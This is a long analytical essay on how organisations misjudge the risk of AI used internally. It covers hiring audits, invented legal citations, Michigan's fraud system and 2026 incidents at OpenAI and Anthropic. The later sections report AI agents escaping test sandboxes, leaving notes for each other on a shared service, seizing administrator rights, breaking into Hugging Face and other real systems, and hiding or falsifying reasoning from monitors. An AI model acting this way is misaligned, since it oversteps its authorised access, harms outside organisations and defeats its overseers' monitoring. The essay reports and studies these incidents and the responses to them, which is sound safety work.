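### New York City's missing audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was meant to reveal bias in automated hiring and promotion tools. Employers that rely heavily on such tools must pay for an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

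The audits compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

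For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since they may have no automated tool or may have decided that their recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Two firms with identical software can reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit, and outsiders cannot check either conclusion.

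Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. A year later there were still few reports to examine. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 44.

New York City did little better at checking the employers. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

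The city also depended on complaints, but when state auditors called its information line to make one, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. *Null Compliance* mentions that its researchers knew of no complaints. Few applicants could tell that a tool had ranked them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through, so the lack of complaints is little evidence that employers' tools were harmless. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

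Regulators can check hiring tools, even if New York's Local Law 144 suggests otherwise. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The auditors could ask the companies how their tools worked, whereas the New York law left employers to decide whether it covered them.

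### Invented court cases

Lawyers use AI to find precedents, draft court documents and review contracts. A language model can invent a precedent that looks real, with plausible parties, a date and a quotation. If nobody checks it, the client may lose the argument, the opponent pays lawyers to look for a case that doesn't exist, and a judge may rely on the invented precedent.

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which two New York lawyers submitted six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and were fined $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It passed 700 entries around the end of 2025, when it was growing by several a day, so the total is certainly much higher now. A large share of the entries concern people who represented themselves, and those cases are not evidence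 of how law firms check their work.

Large, well-staffed firms have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates, who used it to write a brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him, and that he found the problem when he looked up the cases to learn more. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

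K&L Gates's lawyers did not know that AI had produced the outline. They relied on another lawyer's work, as lawyers routinely do, and that lawyer apparently relied on the software. Each side may have thought the other had checked the outline, much as the navigation staff and the pilot each thought the other had done the checking before the Mount Erebus crash.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from 2025, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two court documents without verifying them. The firm had warned its lawyers about invented cases and required approval for using AI in research. The judge thought fines were no longer deterring lawyers, so she removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them, but she did not punish the firm itself. The firm's leaders had evidently recognised the danger, so it is hard to blame the failure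 on their misjudging it.

Manual checks can also miss AI errors. In a copyright case against Anthropic, the company's lawyers at Latham & Watkins asked its AI, Claude, to format a reference to a real article. Claude gave the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the mistake, possibly because the link still led to the right article.

These errors were discovered because the documents left the firm. Opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist. But if an AI summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause, the omission may go unnoticed until there is a dispute, perhaps years later. The hundreds of court cases may only reflect that other people check court filings, so they don't show that AI makes more mistakes in litigation than in contracts or recruitment.

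The same features make this danger unusually easy to reduce. If an AI invents 2% of its citations, a brief with 30 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one fake citation. If someone looks up every case and catches nine in ten of the fakes, the chance falls to about 6%.

Better tools help too. In a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do realistic legal tasks with and without AI. Students who used a tool that retrieves real legal sources worked faster and usually produced better work, with about as many invented references as students who used no AI. Those who used a general reasoning model also improved, but their work contained more invented references. People who have read about the court cases may therefore overestimate the risk of using legal AI with a suitable tool and a simple check.

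### Are exchanges with AI confidential?

Lawyers and employees can also cause harm by what they tell an AI system. In American law, attorney–client privilege lets people keep private what they tell their lawyer to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. If neither applies to a conversation with an AI system, the other side in a lawsuit may be able to demand it.

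Three American rulings reached different results on whether exchanges with AI chatbots are protected from disclosure in legal cases. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in 2024, a Californian judge treated lawyers' questions to ChatGPT as protected work product because they had asked them while preparing a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, the New York judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could see documents that a defendant had made with the consumer version of Claude. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer, that its terms did not promise confidentiality, and that the defendant had not used it on his lawyers' instructions. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT about her case, because ChatGPT was a tool and using it was not the same as showing her work to an opponent.

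The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Lawyers and people representing themselves kept their protection, while a client who had a lawyer but consulted AI independently lost it. None of the three cases involved an ordinary employee using a system the employer had licensed on confidential terms. A personnel manager who asks a public chatbot whether a dismissal would be unlawful seems closest to the defendant in *Heppner*. She would have a stronger, though still uncertain, argument for protection if the company's lawyers had told her to use an approved tool.

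Reviewing the AI's answers would not catch this kind of harm, because the answers could be correct. The company may learn that the exchange was not confidential only when an opponent asks for it.

### Audit firms that do not measure the effect

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate. Their automated tools can search every transaction for unusual ones, whereas a person would have examined a sample. If a tool misses a serious misstatement, investors, lenders and employees may rely on false accounts, and the error may stay hidden until the company is in trouble.

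In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, published a review of automated tools, including AI, at the country's six largest audit firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. All six had procedures for approving tools before auditors used them. But the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly monitored how much staff used the tools.

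The finding does not mean that the tools made audits worse. A tool that examines every transaction could easily outperform a person who checks only a sample, and the approval procedures are a safeguard. But a firm that only counts how many auditors open a program can't tell whether they find more misstatements with it, or whether they begin to examine less themselves because they trust it.

Even an audit firm that wants to measure its AI's errors will find it hard, because nobody knows how many misstatements a set of accounts contains. When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the accounts may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. A recruitment department can at least count the applicants it rejected.

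### Michigan's fraud detector

The worst documented failure of an automated check involved MiDAS, a program that was not AI in the modern sense. Michigan's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013 to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' records and, in many cases, decided without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud.

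Some of the system's rules were crude. According to a lawsuit by claimants, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in four weeks, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the next nine. Her pay averages about $460 a week over the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed benefits.

When the records did not match, the agency sent the claimant questions and allowed ten days for a reply. It often sent the questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If somebody did not answer, the system could treat that as proof of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. People lost savings and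 homes, and some went bankrupt.

The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of the about 40,000 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 in which an employee had some part. That is roughly 44,000 false findings in total. The figure of 93% that news stories often give comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings.

Cases with human involvement had fewer errors, but employees still accused the wrong person in 44% of them. Employees may also have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how many errors they corrected. The error rate is very weak evidence about the AI tools of 2026, but the sequence of a poor rule, a nominal human check and an appeal that few people knew how to use could occur with any technology.

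The agency was slow to recognise the problem, although tens of thousands of people knew they had not committed fraud. Claimants, their lawyers and federal officials pressed it until it stopped the fully automatic decisions in 2015. It eventually refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

The results could have looked excellent from inside the agency. It was finding far more fraud than before, and news reports said its fund for penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million to $69 million. Wrong answers from a public chatbot lead to complaints and refunds, but this system brought in revenue, and the complaints came from people the agency had just classified as dishonest.

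### When the checker fails

Errors in a checking function are hard to see because the mistakes it misses go unrecorded. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 mistakes in invoices each year and its auditors catch 80% of them. The company records 800 mistakes and misses 200. If it then replaces the auditors with an AI tool that catches only half, it records 500 and misses 500. Missed mistakes have more than doubled, but recorded mistakes have fallen by 38%, which managers could easily take for better work by the invoice staff.

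A tool that raises too many alarms can also look good. In Michigan, every false finding added to the amount of fraud the agency appeared to have uncovered. People can take a low count of problems as a sign that the organisation is well run, or a high count as a sign that the checkers are doing their job. To find out whether the tool is accurate, someone has to examine a sample of cases independently.

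Two independent checkers can estimate what both of them missed. Suppose an auditor finds 60 errors in a set of invoices and an AI tool finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The auditor found 30 of the tool's 50, or 60%. If she is equally likely to find any error, her 60 are about 60% of the total, so

total errors ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

Together they found 80 different errors, which leaves about 20 that neither saw. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

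The method fails if the checkers are not independent. If the auditor reads the tool's results first and mostly checks what it flagged, both might find the same 45 errors, and the formula would estimate only 67 errors in total. The organisation would conclude that it had found nearly all of them. The University of Washington experiment suggests this could easily happen, since its participants largely reproduced the recommendations they were shown. Two AI tools built on the same model may also miss the same errors.

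Errors in recruitment could also weaken later checks. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most of the AI models it tested ranked applicants lower if their résumés expressed scepticism about AI. These résumés were professional in tone and stressed verification, accountability and human oversight, which are priorities that suit an auditor. A company that used such a model to recruit for its control functions might gradually fill them with people who are less inclined to question AI. No company is known to have done this, and the effect may be small compared with other influences on hiring.

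Organisations also need to know which tools they have before they can check them. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI they use. The city's list for 2026 contained a record number of tools, but the increase could reflect more AI, better reporting or both.

### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

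Most of these cases became known because somebody sued or a judge objected, so they are far from a random sample. To sue, a person has to know about the harm, connect it to a particular organisation, and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Small errors that affect many people rarely meet those conditions, and neither do errors that nobody notices, so lawsuits will miss much of the harm from internal AI. But lawsuits also leave out the tools that work well, and reporters prefer the most dramatic failures, so nobody can calculate an error rate for office AI from a list of scandals. If victims discover fewer of the internal errors, such a list can also exaggerate how much safer internal AI is than public AI, as complaints did for the invented retail chain.

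Internal use may still be less dangerous than public use. Parents have sued the makers of public chatbots over the deaths of their children, and records of office AI contain nothing directly comparable, although the harm in Michigan was severe and very widespread. The danger premise requires only that the difference in danger be smaller than organisations believe. This is plausible for recruitment, given the evidence that reviewers miss moderate bias and applicants cannot detect it. The case is weaker for court documents, because outsiders check them and a competent reviewer can catch most fabrications. For auditing, there are hardly any measurements to judge by.

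Court records also seldom show what managers believed before a failure. Michigan's agency let a program accuse people of fraud unsupervised, which could mean that its leaders thought the program was reliable or that they wanted to save money. Butler Snow's rules are a rare exception, because they were written before the failure and show that the firm took the risk seriously. A plaintiff can sometimes obtain older emails and risk assessments. If that happens in the Workday case, what employers wrote when they decided to switch on the screening features may be better evidence of misjudgement than the verdict.

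## AI developers' records of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of what their staff saw and decided before internal AI systems did harm. These accounts are better evidence of what people believed than most of the court files on office AI. In July 2026 each company discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests that staff thought were sealed off from the internet. However, both companies wrote their accounts after the event and had reputations to protect. OpenAI brought in METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, but the account of its staff's decisions is mainly its own.

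### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

While OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, agents taking the test went looking for the answers. They had no direct internet access, but they got around this by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, most of the trouble came from agents running on a research prototype that the company never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could also use.

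In May agents had begun leaving notes for one another in the shared service, using it as a kind of message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI describes no action in response.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised there was no need to stop the test. The agents had taken administrator rights over the service the day before, but nobody discovered this for another eight days.

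Late on 4 July the service failed under the agents' heavy use. Staff investigated the next day and this time found signs of the break-in. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and reported the flaw to the service's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way to the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, because it might hold answers to the test. They took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff back to the test, but they saw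 no link with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

### What had not reached OpenAI's leaders

Responders found the message board on 27 June. When staff repaired the shared service in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Freudenburg's arithmetic predicts that information will be lost in long reporting chains, although in this case it probably had to pass through only a few people.

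A team knew in May that agents could reach the internet, on-call staff knew in June that agents were sharing information, and responders knew in July that agents had taken over a service. Each group's finding could look like a separate fault, but together they meant that the agents' isolation had already failed. Any agent that found a new way out could also tell the others, so repairing one flaw was unlikely to be enough.

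An organisation can misjudge a risk in this way even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose a leader who knows about only one repaired flaw puts the chance of another escape at 5%, while someone who knows all three findings would put it at 40%. The leader's estimate may be the best she can make with what she knows, but the organisation as a whole had the evidence for 40%, so it underestimated the risk eightfold. Such an error can occur without any illusion of control if the findings don't reach the people who judge the risk.

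The decision of 27 June may look worse in hindsight than it was, because the people on call did not know that a break-in would follow the alert two weeks later. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so scanning a network could have looked like part of the task. If staff had seen hundreds of similar alerts come to nothing, letting the test run might have been reasonable. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts there had been or why staff gave the advice they did. It concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

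The sighting in May is harder to excuse because nobody needed to predict anything. The shared service was supposed to keep agents off the internet, and a team had seen it fail. METR had also given a general warning, concluding from its assessment in February and March that internal agents could plausibly start small operations without permission. This is at least a rough benchmark from before the event, although it did not show which alert OpenAI should worry about.

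### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day its staff had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April.

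The models had been doing exercises in which a player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

The damage was real but limited. In one case a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

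Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, in which a model had broken into real systems in January. Nobody at the company noticed for about seven months, until staff collecting records for METR in August came across a batch that the search had left out. Anthropic disclosed the incident in a later assessment. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million records, found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

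In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office dates the earliest incident to April, so its criticism is stronger because it did not rest on the January case.

Anthropic's July report may also contain the clearest statement by any developer of why internal tests can seem safe. It says that a test range of fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing inside it is real. But the danger came from an agent that could leave the range, not from the range's contents. The remark is weak evidence of what people thought beforehand, because Anthropic wrote it afterwards and does not say that its own staff had reasoned this way.

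Anthropic also changed its explanation of what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had described the real systems as simulated. In the later assessment, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Anthropic attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. The July explanation also left staff more in control, because people can close an open connection much more easily than they can correct a model's judgement.

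### The odds of finding a rare break-in

In July Anthropic found six runs with a break-in among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that, before anyone suspected a problem, a careful manager had picked 1,000 of these runs at random and examined each one perfectly. The chance of finding no break-in would have been

(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 runs with no break-ins excludes only rates above 0.3%, which is about 70 times the rate Anthropic found. The sample would have needed about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six runs with break-ins. In each of those six runs, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours, so nobody could have read many records of that length.

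A careful spot check would therefore almost certainly have reassured Anthropic, so it would be unfair to blame its staff for not finding the break-ins by chance. But they found three incidents in a day by searching for one specific sign, internet access where there should have been none. For the wider search, an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million records, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

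Checking the test environment would have been even simpler. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped. One such check could have exposed the problem behind all six runs, whereas reading records at random means investigating each run separately.

The rate is a poor measure of danger because it depends on what one counts. Seven runs with a break-in (the fourth incident added one) among 481 million records is about one in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500, but the harm is practically the same. Most of the added records came from other kinds of work, where a break-in was presumably much less likely.

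### Safeguards that covered only customers

Both companies had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with their public models. They had a good reason, since a test of how well a model can hack is of little use if a filter blocks its attempts. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that these protections were "intentionally not enabled". Without them, the danger depended almost entirely on whether the isolation held.

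Feeling in control can make it look sensible to turn off an agent's safeguards for a test. The chance of harm is the chance that the agent escapes times the chance that an escaped agent does damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards reduce the second chance from 50% to 5%. Staff who think the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000 will calculate that turning the safeguards off raises the risk of harm from 0.005% to 0.05%, which may be acceptable for a good test. If the true chance of escape is 1 in 20, the risk rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. The staff have weighed the risk against the benefit correctly, but they have overestimated how well the agent is isolated.

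OpenAI later tested how readily a model breaks into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. In preliminary experiments, a reviewing system OpenAI offers its customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the test runs it examined. Anthropic similarly concluded that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it found in July.

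This is some of the most direct evidence for the danger premise, because it compares internal and public conditions on the same kind of task. But it compares rates per task, so if customers gave the public system 1,000 times as many tasks of this kind, a hundredfold lower rate would still produce ten times as many break-ins. Customers also include people who want to cause harm. And the result comes from a hacking test with many tasks that no model can solve, which creates an unusually strong incentive to look for answers elsewhere.

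Safeguards were also missing outside tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with the company's contractors, or about 400,000 a day. A company has some protection because it knows who its contractors are, but at this volume even very rare misuse matters. If one chat in ten million had sought real help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such chats.

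Anthropic may have left the contractors out on purpose because it felt in control of the risk, or it may have overlooked them because the risk was less noticeable. Outside researchers constantly try to get past the filters on public models and would probably have noticed within days if those filters were missing, but they could not test a channel that only contractors used.

### Felt control and salience compared

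The two companies' break-ins look similar from outside, but they support different parts of the explanation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff relied on to keep models off the internet | Real barriers, which the agents defeated | A sealed environment, which had an open connection |
| Warnings before discovery | A sighting in May, an alert in June, a failed service in July | None that staff noticed |
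| What led to the discovery | An alert on 19 July and contact with Hugging Face | News of OpenAI's incident |
| Time from break-in to discovery | Nine days for Hugging Face | About seven months for the January incident |

Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have felt highly in control of their tests. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" even when it announced that agents had escaped from it. Anthropic was confident enough that its test environment was isolated to state this as a fact in the models' instructions. OpenAI had some control but overestimated it, while Anthropic had no control over its models' internet access. Neither company compared these tests with its public products, so the accounts do not show that staff felt more in control of internal AI than of external AI.

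The salience premise fits Anthropic well. Nothing about its past tests changed between 20 July and 23 July, when the review began, but a competitor's accident had drawn attention to the hazard. The records were already on Anthropic's computers, and staff needed only a day to find three incidents in them. This is close to a natural experiment, though with only one company, and it suggests that Anthropic had missed the incidents through lack of attention rather than lack of ability to find them.

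OpenAI's case fits the premise less well, because the danger drew somebody's attention three times. A shared service that stops working is hard to miss. Staff repaired it and carried on, much as people in the near-miss experiments mistook a lucky escape for a success. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI does not report how confident anyone felt when the tests resumed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who blames the speed at which both companies work.

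OpenAI could also take internal danger seriously when staff saw it for themselves. On 20 July, the day it made the connection with Hugging Face, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who describes the model as well loved and says that withdrawing it slowed the company's own work.

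That model's users were watching it do work they cared about, whereas the ExploitGym agents ran automatically on a prototype that few people used. OpenAI's checks on models' written reasoning had likewise concentrated on agents that wrote code for staff, not on research and testing. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Some kinds of internal use are evidently much more noticeable than others, and a premise about internal use in general obscures this difference.

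Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts said that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came from preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. It is easier to call the weaknesses preventable afterwards, but an open internet connection is a common fault that ordinary checks can find.

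### Tens of thousands of incidents

The July break-ins were a small part of a much longer list of incidents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around safeguards, setting up message boards and leaving test environments. Some cases happened in internal testing and others in the real world.

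The high total is hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some incidents come from tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most caused no known harm in the real world. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so a problem in 4% of 500,000 tests would produce 20,000 incidents. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but it could not solve the tasks in those experiments any other way.

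The total suggests that the short list of incidents known earlier had given little information about how models behaved inside these companies. It does not show that internal use had become more dangerous since July, because the companies had only just begun searching old records on this scale, and a company that had not searched would have had nothing to report.

According to Mills's sources, some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expected later incidents to be less severe, because controls had improved and the test had been unusual. They may be right about severity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the worst incident the company had seen, and none disclosed later, as of late September, was as severe. But by then OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.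 Other executives and researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that anyone could prevent all such behaviour. So even after July, when the danger was clear, people in the industry disagreed widely about how large it was.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's older policy, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, tied most of its precautions to release. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before deployment, but OpenAI required them during development only if the model reached the next level, "Critical". A model could therefore be very good at hacking without needing those safeguards while it stayed in the laboratory.

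The "Critical" rule became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as evidence of growing risk, and the company disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks.

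Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also aims to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff who receive a serious alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

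This is probably the most useful of the changes, because it does not require anyone to judge correctly how dangerous an unfamiliar event is. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Repeated false alarms could also lead staff to dismiss alerts too quickly, and if there are no more accidents, staff may become less vigilant, as happened at the Alaskan oil port.

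Despite the new monitoring, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue the kind of training that rewards a model for success. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI describes that standard as a goal and does not claim to have met it.

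OpenAI tightened its rules again in November. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. If Nordgren and colleagues are right about volition, having to approve internal use could make the danger seem greater.

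The review's effect will depend on who can refuse permission. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's executives can reject, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. This arrangement is less independent than the challenge American bank supervisors expect for an ordinary credit model.

Anthropic resumed its hacking tests after introducing stricter rules for the outside firms that run them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It has also given METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. But Anthropic's own checks showed that a new type of monitor would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most.

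Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from very low in February to low in its August risk report. Ordinary organisations almost never publish dated ratings of the risk they perceive. But the August report covers the period to 15 July, a week before Anthropic found the break-ins, so it is not clear how far they influenced the rating.

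### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some staff at both companies thought their newest models were too dangerous to release. Mills describes models so capable that researchers find them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing false reasoning for the people who monitor them. A few of the people she spoke to think the companies should stop training new models. Others want to keep the strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit indirectly through products for science, mathematics and business.

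OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also has an unreleased model, known as Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to sell it.

Keeping such models internal would not have prevented any of the July break-ins, all of which happened in internal tests. There is still a reasonable case for doing so, because it denies the models to malicious customers and gives the developer time to work on safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which is better evidence that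 it believes this than the statement alone.

A model that is unsafe to use internally may be even less safe to release, so the two sides can both be right. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model would create 100 units of risk, of which 60 come from malicious customers, 20 from theft or misuse by staff, and 20 from the model's own actions. Keeping the model internal removes the 60 and leaves 40. If the developer then runs many more agents with fewer safeguards, and the risk from the model's own actions triples, the total is 80, which is still lower than if it had released the model. If that risk rises fivefold, the total is 120, which is higher. How much a developer reduces risk by not releasing a model therefore depends largely on what it lets its own staff do with it.

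Delaying a release has a similar effect. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. If a release takes three extra months and staff keep using the model in the meantime, customers are safer for those months, but the internal risk continues for longer.

Several of the staff who spoke to Mills thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. People who talk to a reporter about such fears are not a random sample of employees. Still, OpenAI's own report describes a smaller gap of this kind between staff and leaders in early July.

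Reserving models for internal use would also make that gap harder for outsiders to see. Customers and independent researchers could no longer find a model's faults, and the confidential summaries that California requires can contain only what the developer has noticed. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that models inside these companies have often not gone through much safety testing, and that outsiders cannot rely entirely on the companies to report how safe the models are. In July, Hugging Face could detect the attack because it took place on the company's own computers. If an agent had damaged only its developer's research, no outsider could have noticed.

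## Explanations other than misperception

An organisation can have weak safeguards on internal AI without anyone having underestimated the danger. A manager who judges a risk correctly may still do nothing about it, because the harm would fall on somebody else or because removing the risk would slow the work. She may also be right that an internal system is safer than a public one, or she may judge the internal system correctly and exaggerate the danger of the public one. These explanations could produce the same behaviour as misjudging the risk of internal use, but they differ in what managers believe and what would change their decisions.

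| Explanation | How managers judge the danger | What should change their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception of internal use | Internal danger too low | Evidence of the real danger |
| The harm falls on others | Correctly | Having to pay for the harm |
| Internal use really is safer | Correctly | Giving the AI wider access |
| The risk serves a purpose | Correctly | A safer way to achieve the purpose, or competitors slowing down too |
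| Public use is overrated | Public danger too high | Evidence of how rarely public systems cause serious harm |

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. METR applies the term to powerful models inside AI developers, which can put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Rejected job applicants and falsely accused benefit claimants bear the same kind of cost.

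Suppose an internal AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing harm that would cost the firm £1 million and outsiders £20 million. A safeguard that costs £50,000 a year would remove 80% of that chance, or 0.8 percentage points. Its value each year is

0.008 × £1 million = £8,000 to the firm, and

0.008 × £21 million = £168,000 to everyone together.

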